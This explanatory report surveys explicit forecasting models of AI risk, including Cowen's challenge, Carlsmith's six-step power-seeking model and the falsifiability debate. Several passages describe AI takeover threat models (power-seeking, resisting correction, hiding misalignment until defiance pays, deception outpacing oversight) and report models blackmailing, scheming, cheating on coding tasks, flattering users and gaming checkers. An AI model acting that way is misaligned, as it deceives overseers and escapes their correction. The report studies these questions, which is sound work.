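# Explicit world models of advanced AI development: who is asked for them, what they must contain and how they are tested

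## What an explicit world model of AI development is

An explicit world model of AI development is a stated account of what causes what as artificial intelligence advances, and it yields predictions that other people can check. The phrase comes up mostly in arguments about risk, when people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe and people who think it won't ask each other to explain which developments lead to which, how fast, and what would be observed along the way if the account were right. The model may be a page of prose or a computer program. It is explicit if its author sets out the steps, so that a critic can reject one without rejecting the rest.

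Forecasters also use "world model" for a person's unwritten beliefs. The essay *Grading World Models* treats forecasting as a test of such beliefs, because a model that only explains the past may fit nothing beyond the answers its owner already knew. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* sorts the subject into variables, such as AI capabilities and AI incidents, and traces how each affects the others. Those links matter because forecasts constrain one another. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* points out that a forecaster who answers questions one at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Most conflicts are less obvious. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI takes over AI research by 2028, and a 5% chance that AI far better than the best humans exists by 2040. These forecasts don't contradict each other,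 but anyone who holds both is committed to believing that something will probably hold progress back for a decade or more after AI takes over the research, and should be able to say what.

Machine-learning researchers use "world model" differently, to mean a part of an AI system that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action, as Chu, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). A robot with a world model can predict that a cup will fall before pushing it off the table. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that the model must also infer what the system cannot directly observe. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the policy research organisation RAND, reports the computer scientist Yann LeCun's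 argument that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models. LeCun means the machine's internal representation of its surroundings, whereas someone who complains that AI sceptics lack a world model means that the sceptics have not written down an argument. This report uses the term in the second sense from here on.

### Basic terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and Sarma and colleagues list eight, from AI that matches a typical human in most professions to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when a named level of capability will arrive, so it is close to useless without a definition of that level. According to the RAND review, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist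 who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is predicting when the first system will be able to do the work and the economist is predicting when it will spread through the economy.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines "much better" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. People argue about its speed partly because they measure it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time and calls takeoff fast only if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles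 over four years before it ever doubles in one. The two measures can give different results if the gains stay inside a laboratory for a while.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI spends on it. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, introduced the metric in 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

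### One claim in five forms

The claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2030, for example, is too vague to settle a bet on. It could mean only that AI systems are integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) observed was already true in January 2026, or it could mean that no human takes any part in the research.

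The simplest fix is to give a probability for a more strictly defined event. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit below 30% for full automation by the same date, up from around 15%. From the numbers alone, a reader can see that they differ by a factor of two but not why. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Clark describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which is arguably a lower bar than research that actually runs without people. Both authors give reasons in their essays, and a critic would have to start from those reasons rather than from the numbers.

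A trend line supplies some evidence. In December 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2030, it will reach about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year. To turn this into a prediction about research, someone still has to argue that an AI which completes year-long tasks half the time can replace a research staff. The choice of tasks also matters a great deal. Redwood Research expected horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy to check. The trend line also doesn't show what would change the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in computing power, investment and energy can continue to 2030, and names substantial automation of AI research among the most credible reasons for a break in trend. The event in the claim could therefore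 break the trend used to forecast it.

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of one way events could go. Written as a scenario, the claim might be that in 2028 a leading company lets its agents choose and run experiments overnight. By the spring of 2029 its researchers mostly read summaries. A rival six months behind drops its own human review to keep up, and in 2030 the last human sign-off is removed. Unlike a trend line, the story includes a motive, which here is competition. It doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is, or whether the ending would be the same if the rival behaved differently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of this kind, accepts that being concrete means depicting one of many possible futures.

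A quantitative model is a set of equations and estimated inputs that turns assumptions into dates or probabilities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters and two main equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

S is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and S′ is its rate of growth. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, while β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the level of CS at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how readily better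 AI turns into more automation. The two equations form a loop because, as f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, software improves faster and f rises again.

The same equations define the AI research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. If AI does half the tasks (f = 0.5), people have twice as much time for each of the others, a multiplier of 1/(1 − f) = 2. METR put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which makes the multiplier 1.33 to 2. At 99% automation it is 100. But this multiplier applies only to labour, and research also needs computing power. With α at 0.25, inside METR's range, a hundredfold gain in labour raises the pace of research only about 3.2 times (100 to the power 0.25) if computing power and software stay the same. At 99% automation, two people who agree on all these numbers can therefore quote speed-ups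 that differ about thirtyfold, if one means the gain in labour and the other means the gain in the pace of research.

METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032, so on these inputs that much automation by 2030 is less likely than not. A critic can also see that faster-diminishing returns to software work (a higher β) and slower automation (a lower v) delay the date most, while other parameters matter little. The equations don't separately represent research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running, or the way AI-driven growth in the wider economy could feed back into AI. They also keep f below 100%, so Clark's event, research with no human involved, cannot happen in this model at any date. Kwa deliberately built in this limit as a conservative assumption.

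A world model is the causal account that a scenario illustrates and a quantitative model puts numbers on. For this claim, the account might be that agents take over coding and running experiments, which makes experiments cheaper. Cheaper experiments yield better algorithms, which in turn yield better agents. Scarce chips and poor research taste slow this loop but do not stop it. This account can be checked, because it implies that progress should speed up as the automated share of research rises. If the share rises and the pace stays flat, at least one step in the account is wrong. Sarma and colleagues warn that this could happen, since more automation may be needed just to keep the current pace. The account also has implications for company value per employee. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that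 the median expert expects this figure to grow by about 40% at top AI companies by the end of 2030, from $14.2 million to $20 million. Anyone who expects AI to be running those companies' research by then should probably expect a bigger rise, or explain why the companies will keep so many people. The causal account does not supply magnitudes on its own. Without some estimate of how much the chip shortage slows the loop, it is about equally consistent with the claim coming true in 2029 and in 2045.

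### Median and mode

Many disputes about AI forecasts turn on two summary figures that ordinary speech runs together. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the chance of the event reaches 50%. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster holds these made-up views about when AI will automate AI research:

| Period | Chance it arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
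|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

The mode is 2028 and the median is 2030. This forecaster can correctly say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that the event probably won't have happened by the end of 2028. The median is later than the mode because the event can come much later than 2028 but not much sooner, which skews the distribution.

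If 2027 and 2028 pass with no automation and no other relevant news, the remaining 70 percentage points rescale to 100, and the median moves from 2030 to 2033. The original table already implied this shift, though an onlooker could mistake it for a forecaster postponing a failed prediction, which does sometimes happen.

Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast of when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The 50% date is five years after the 10% date, but more than fifty years before the 90% date. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was also a mode. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November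 2025 explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Where scenarios come from

Scenario writing began as a way to plan without predicting. According to Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, wrote out alternative paths to nuclear war to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently, and he saw no need for probabilities. Kahn (1967) wrote in *The Use of Scenarios* that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device"; it was meant to make analysts face details and notice the points where a decision sends events down another branch. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, which began trying it in 1971. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first set varied obvious unknowns such as economic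 growth, and managers could not use it. His team then studied the interests of each oil producer. They saw, for example, that Iran's reserves would start to shrink within ten years, which would give Iran a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. That analysis is the part of the method closest to a world model, and it prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* follows Kahn in using scenarios to plan rather than predict. It offers five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, against which policymakers can test their plans. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues instead state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so their scenario can be graded against what happens, as Kahn's never had to be.

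### Why people want explicit models in 2026

Governments and companies are making AI policy while informed people disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, compare a survey of AI researchers, with medians of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition, with forecasts from leaders of AI laboratories who expected AGI within one to four years. Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. A minister can't just average 2028 and 2047 and plan for 2037, because neither camp may have any particular reason to expect that date. It would help more to know which assumption separates the two camps and whether anything observable in the next year bears on it. This is why people ask for explicit models,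 and it raises the questions of who should provide one, what it must contain, and how anyone can test it before the events it describes have happened.

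## The demand that people who warn of AI risk produce a model

The best-known request for a model went to people who expect catastrophe. In April 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the leading attempt at a canonical paper on AGI risk. He wanted a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that worked towards showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 named a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no such calibration, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is not a refereed article. Cowen had also asked people who ought to know, and one answered "zero". He posted the GPT-4 exchange on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, and took it to mean, more or less, that there is no such paper.

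Cowen valued refereeing partly because it would make the idea more credible to scientists and to him. He also thought that referees give authors a kind of feedback that online forums don't. He granted that top journals can be closed or unfair, and suggested that authors post the paper and the referee reports online for others to judge, then try a lesser journal. He asked readers what a young person would infer from the same scarcity of published models in a less emotional field. He left the question open, but the implied answer is that the person would doubt the field's claims. He also wrote that none of this makes the claims about extreme AI risk wrong.

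A month later, he made a more sweeping claim on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that in some 20 years of serious discussion nobody had made one. With COVID or climate change, he said, people may dislike the models, but they can see the assumptions and test the results against data. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also has a political motive, because he thinks the worriers are too willing to restrict freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

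### Does a missing model count against the risk?

Cowen never set the argument out step by step, but it seems to need something like these premises:

1. If AI has a large chance of ending in catastrophe, someone can write down how as a model.
2. If the case were sound, its advocates would have produced that model by now, since they think the whole future is at stake.
3. Referees would expose the errors in a bad model, so a published one deserves more trust than an essay.

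Cowen argues that the risk can be modelled because it is said to be so large. If the chance is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, surely someone can demonstrate the basic mechanics. One commenter on the LessWrong post replied by imagining a request, made ten million years ago, for a model, testable against data, in which the descendants of apes threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Apes and sloths lived on different continents, a sloth would have won a fight, and there was no trend of apes killing more and more sloths to extrapolate. A forecaster would have had to tell speculative stories about apes that invent weapons, and the commenter doubted that Cowen would count those as a mathematical model.

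This reply answers the demand for data, but it doesn't show that nobody could have written a model. Suppose a forecaster had thought of weapons and assumed (the numbers are invented) that sloths can increase by at most 3% a year while armed hunters kill 5%. The population then shrinks by about 2% a year, and a million sloths are gone in roughly 700 years. This trivial model gets the mechanism right, but the forecaster could not have worked out the probability that an ape would ever make a spear. Cowen is therefore probably right that advocates can model the mechanics, at least conditionally. However, the 30% or 80% he wanted them to justify depends mostly on whether the conditions hold, and we lack the data to estimate that.

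His own examples are mixed in the same way. A commenter under *A model based approach to AI existential risk* pointed out that epidemiologists have equations for how a virus spreads, but that how the public responds is a sociological question. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether the United States and China will fight over Taiwan either, and people run war games and ask experts instead.

Others rejected modelling altogether. When *Tyler Cowen's challenge* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called any mathematical model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical paths lead to AGI or what such a system would want. If there is too much uncertainty to build a model, there is also too much to claim confidently that the chance of doom is 90%. The same reader also dismissed the argument over whether the figure is 1%, 10% or 99%.

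As Cowen worded it on EconTalk, the claim that no model existed was false. Seven years earlier, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had written *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which a journal had accepted. The paper uses fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that would produce it, and marks where interventions could interrupt those events. Cowen could fairly answer that he had asked in April for a model showing that the risk is high, and that mapping the pathways doesn't show this. He had looked at several papers by then and thought none came close to doing so.

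How much the lack of a calibrated model should count against AI risk depends on how surprising that lack would be if the risk were real. Someone who starts out 30% confident in the risk might think a calibrated model would exist by now with 60% probability if the risk is real, and with 20% probability if it isn't, since people also model imaginary dangers. Learning that no such model exists should lower their confidence to about 18%. If they instead think the field is small, short of data and in the habit of publishing on forums, they might put those probabilities at 20% and 10%, and their confidence should fall only to about 28%. Cowen's argument from motivation favours the first pair of numbers. He wrote that people who fear for the whole world should be obsessed with producing such a paper, if only to convince everyone else. Many of them evidently thought other work, such as solving the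 safety problem itself, was a better use of their time.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the answer that comes closest to a model of catastrophe, and it was already two years old when the demand was made. The report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The report's concern is that a system whose objectives went wrong in training would have a reason to seek power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective.

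He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
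| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is roughly 5%. Carlsmith explains both 40% figures, which affect the result a lot. For the first, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves in the circumstances it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems beforehand. For the second, on the fifth step, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

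In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual steps, so it doesn't show which ones he had revised. A reader who now regards the first two steps as settled can still set both to 100%, leave the rest unchanged and get a total of 9.9%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his numbers were rough. His low and high guesses for each step gave an overall probability ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't involve all six steps. He was also generally suspicious of such specific visions of the future, and he admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

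The report provides the full mechanism Cowen requested, so critics can identify the step they reject. But it is not calibrated to data. Its inputs are one person's judgments, and no dataset could have produced the 40% on the third step. An economist would probably also want the companies' behaviour to follow from their incentives, whereas Carlsmith discusses the incentives in prose and then assigns a percentage. A reader who put the report forward on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that Cowen would like it.

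The report is also a fair test of the premise about referees, because Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review it and give their own numbers. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that the framing pushes estimates down because readers are asked whether the world avoids a catastrophe, rather than whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Participants in a later workshop found that the trillion-dollar stage doesn't fit a quiet takeover, in which an AI gains resources legally and works through manipulation. They also wanted to split the third step in two, because the chance that someone builds a misaligned system differs from the difficulty of building an aligned one. If some developers build aligned systems, those systems might help defend against the misaligned ones.

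A good referee would have raised these points, and addressing them could have improved the report. But none of them helps much in deciding whether the third step deserves 40% or 80%. Reviewers can check definitions and logic, but they have no special knowledge of how likely something is when it has never happened. Cowen does have a point about who does the reviewing, because these reviewers were AI safety researchers and Carlsmith himself worried that his circle would bias him. A journal could have brought in reviewers from outside that circle.

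### MTAIR, biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's steps into software. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents it as an interactive diagram of about 150 linked parts, in which users can replace any of the probabilities and see how the total changes. It includes the reviewers' estimates, whose median is 9.15%. Some reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown. The others disagreed enormously. The MTAIR team remarks that one expert may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. The team fitted a curve to the spread of opinion, which put about one expert in ten above 17% and one in twenty above 27%.

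The software also exposes a mistake that is hard to see on paper, which is to treat the median risk estimate as the chance of catastrophe. A forum author writing as Froolow had argued that Carlsmith's estimate falls once the calculation includes uncertainty about each input. In the MTAIR model the median does fall, from 5% to about 0.75%, but the chance of catastrophe is the average, which doesn't change as long as the uncertainties about the steps are independent. Suppose there are just two steps, and each independently has an equal chance of having a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%.

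The MTAIR team hopes that a shared model will get opponents to argue about assumptions. It cites a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after modellers got involved. Engineers and marine biologists can inspect an oil platform, but the MTAIR model relies on the same judgments about AI as Carlsmith's report, plus some less direct ones, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have come true. It shows how its parts fit together, as Cowen requested, but has no more data than Carlsmith's report to support the crucial steps.

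Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as biological anchors, uses more data but covers less of the path. Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using biology for reference points. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person who learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, uses about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how the computation needed to train neural networks grows with their size. Cotra then forecast hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and willingness to spend to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. The median estimate was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040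 in 2022.

This is calibration of the kind Cowen had in mind, and anyone can check the price and spending forecasts along the way. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the answer depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is again a judgment. The result is a date, which corresponds to the first of Carlsmith's six steps and would be the same whether the AI turned out friendly or hostile.

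Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) came out three months before Cowen's post and is probably the nearest thing to an economist's model. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated the time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In his model, companies invest in chips and research, AI takes over part of the research, and the improved AI attracts more investment and takes over more, much as in METR's equations. His median estimate was about three years. The model doesn't cover AI turning against people, so it doesn't meet the request for an account of how the world ends. It is relevant to Carlsmith's fifth step, because Carlsmith argued that rapid progress leaves less time to notice failures and correct them. Neither Davidson nor Carlsmith calculated how much a mere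 three years, rather than thirty, should raise Carlsmith's 40%.

Loops like Davidson's need to be tested against familiar cases, and another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a good test. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, and their number grows explosively until the ore runs out. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can also improve itself, but nobody expects that to lead to runaway growth. The difference is how quickly the returns diminish. The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of this, with the caveat that a model would need more work if it predicted that a self-improving AI would destroy humanity in 1982.

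One commenter sent Cowen a simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI gets better at deception than humans are at oversight. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence, which seems fair, since whoever writes such a simulation chooses the outcome along with the assumptions. In a later interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him a formal growth model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a tenfold rise in population yields explosive growth. Cowen rejected it as "far too much a one-factor model". He had found the assumption he disbelieved, which is what he had asked for the chance to do with a model from people worried about AI risk. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, so he presumably disagrees with Carlsmith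 about a step after the first.

More than three years later, advocates have only partly met the challenge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop on the technical side of such models, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative. Researchers tend to express their uncertainty in narratives or sets of scenarios and seldom give explicit probabilities.

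### The falsifiability objection

Other critics ask for predictions about existing AI systems rather than equations. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, accept that nobody can exhibit a hostile superintelligence in advance. But they argue that a theory of how training shapes motives should also apply to systems that people are training now, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

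Barnett and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight, because developers train chatbots to sound friendly, and many different goals could produce friendly talk. Barnett and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning, people should suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies could be either a kind gesture or poisoned. Nobody takes the second possibility seriously without some specific sign of malice. The comparison is somewhat weak, because people know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison anyone, but they have no experience with AIs much more capable than humans.

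Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems in an online appendix. They list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, several models choosing to let a person die in a scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. They add the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's Grok, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and chatbots that drove people to delusion or suicide. They think a theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and that every item is recognisably human, so the list fits a theory of human drives better.

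This list seems unlikely to show which of the two theories is right. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do wrong will have some human precedent. Unless Barnett and colleagues specify which behaviour would count as non-human, their own theory is about as hard to refute as the one they attack. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, since people's preferences differ too and a single selfish, superintelligent human would be dangerous enough.

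Another reader defended arguments that make no early predictions. Some dangerous behaviour only appears once a model is capable enough. A model that can't work out how to deceive its trainers won't deceive them, so its good behaviour reveals little about a model that can. If a person can already think of a way to do it, the reader argued, that is reason enough to worry that a more capable AI will find it. When researchers provoke deception in a weak model, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This explains why there is little evidence, but doesn't make up for the lack of it. To make the argument testable, its defenders would have to name the level of ability at which deception should start to appear without provocation.

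Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster will lose, though nobody can forecast the moves. But people believe the beginner will lose because they have seen thousands of such games, and there is no such record for a first encounter with superintelligence.

A better reply is that a prediction only tests a theory against a rival that predicts something else. Suppose one person thinks AIs behave well because developers have aligned them, and another thinks they behave well because rebellion would currently fail. Both expect good behaviour this year. If that makes the pessimist's theory unfalsifiable, the optimist's is too, and the demand for early predictions also applies to people who doubt the risk. This reply still doesn't justify confidence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a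 response to the essay, accepts that a theory of doom should predict something about earlier systems. Its author is wary of high probabilities because pessimists give very different arguments, but isn't much reassured by their disagreement, since the field is young.

The two sides also disagree about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum from weak to strong AIs. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and say AIs will spend time in that middle range, where people can observe failures and fix them. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and fixed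 problems. Carlsmith's position is partway between these views. He expected a good number of warning shots from earlier systems before any trillion-dollar failure. But he also thought a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because open defiance wouldn't yet be worth the risk, so on his account a decade without visible failures wouldn't settle whether AI systems were aligned.

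Each side currently accepts the tests that suit it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as evidence but discount friendliness. Barnett and colleagues count everyday friendliness and the record of fixes, but discount misbehaviour when it looks human or when someone has provoked it with adversarial prompts. Some observations would be harder for either side to dismiss. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in current systems, such as flattery and cheating on tests. An AI that kept pursuing, unprompted and across many unrelated tasks, a goal that nobody trained into it and no human would share would be strong evidence against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares object that friendly talk is poor evidence of what is going on inside a model. They should therefore accept evidence from a reliable method of reading a model's goals from its internal workings,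 even if it showed that the goals were fine.

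## The demand that people who doubt AI risk state what they expect

"AI will not cause a catastrophe" is also a forecast. A critic who believes it must expect something else, perhaps that progress will stall, that AIs will become very capable but stay under control, or that companies will adopt them slowly enough to leave time to fix whatever breaks. Events could contradict any of these forecasts, but a critic who only looks for mistakes in other people's models never has to pick one. People who worry about AI have therefore put Cowen's challenge to the doubters and asked them for a model.

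One forum dispute shows how the argument usually goes. A critic had said that a theory of intelligence that gives 99% odds of doom should yield some surprising predictions about the years before it, just as anyone who predicts doom by asteroid should be able to say where in the sky to look. Another participant called the demand for falsifiable claims a "symmetric weapon", since rivals who expect the same events are equally hard to refute. In this participant's view, people who expected doom had made testable claims that set them apart from most of the public, who didn't expect general, agent-like AI in their lifetimes, but none that set them apart from someone who expected the same AI and a good outcome. The participant asked readers to imagine the roles reversed, with optimists publishing long arguments that AI will go well while scattered pessimists pick holes in them and ask for a falsifiable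 claim.

Some doubters commit themselves to more than others. The claim that AI won't kill everyone is compatible with any amount of scheming and sabotage short of extinction. Someone who adds "because training gives it roughly the motives we want" also implies that AIs will go on behaving well when nobody is checking, so evidence that they don't would count against that view. Only someone who holds this second view can count a year without scheming or sabotage as support for it.

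Kokotajlo and colleagues offer $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing their minds so much that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $100 for pointing out an error. They also offer to bet, and they list *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as earlier works that would meet the bar for an alternative scenario, though not as winners. The last of these does not describe a future that a doubter of AI risk would expect. The $2,500 prize is small for the work involved.

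Critics can do less work by writing only the part they disagree with. Kokotajlo and colleagues invite them to branch off from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. In *AI 2027*, an AI that can do the best human coder's job arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. A critic who accepts the first date but not the second could write an alternative account of just those nine months, showing what slows progress.

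*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a scenario called "Plateau" in which AI stalls. In it, models still fumble basic reasoning in 2026 and a shortage of data limits progress. CFG meant the scenario as a planning aid, but anyone who believed it could have checked it by now. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), cites METR data showing that time horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024, faster than before. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The scenario was more accurate in predicting that agents would learn to game the software that checks their work.

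### Reasons for not offering a model

Many doubters think they don't owe anyone a model, because the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim. Williams takes this argument seriously. Extraordinary things rarely happen, and the people making the claim predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. Someone who has heard many prophecies of the end of the world, all wrong, has good reason to start with a low probability for the next one.

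But a low starting probability doesn't determine how far the evidence should move anyone. The starting probability also depends on what the claim is compared with. Prophecies of doom have a terrible record, but more capable species and societies have fairly often displaced weaker ones. Cautious forecasters can also badly underestimate AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance do occur, so one miss doesn't discredit the superforecasters' method, but it is a reason not to rely on that method alone.

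Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a more specific version of the objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He is right that long chains are weak. But if the chain has six steps, as Carlsmith's does, and a doubter gives each a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 to the power 6, or about 1.6%, which is still alarming. To get below one in a thousand, the doubter needs the steps to average about 32%, or one of them to be nearly impossible. Calling the steps dubious doesn't justify probabilities that low, so the doubter would have to say which step fails and why.

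Societies assign the burden of proof differently for different purposes, so it doesn't favour any particular policy either. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Whether AI companies should be treated like defendants or like drug companies depends on who ought to bear the harm from a mistake, which the strangeness of the claim doesn't determine.

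Other people say that they don't know. This may be the right position for most of us, but it rules out being confident that nothing will happen. Another participant in the forum dispute argued that the burden falls on anyone who claims to be nearly certain, putting the risk above 90% or below 5%, because nobody has published a model good enough to justify either.

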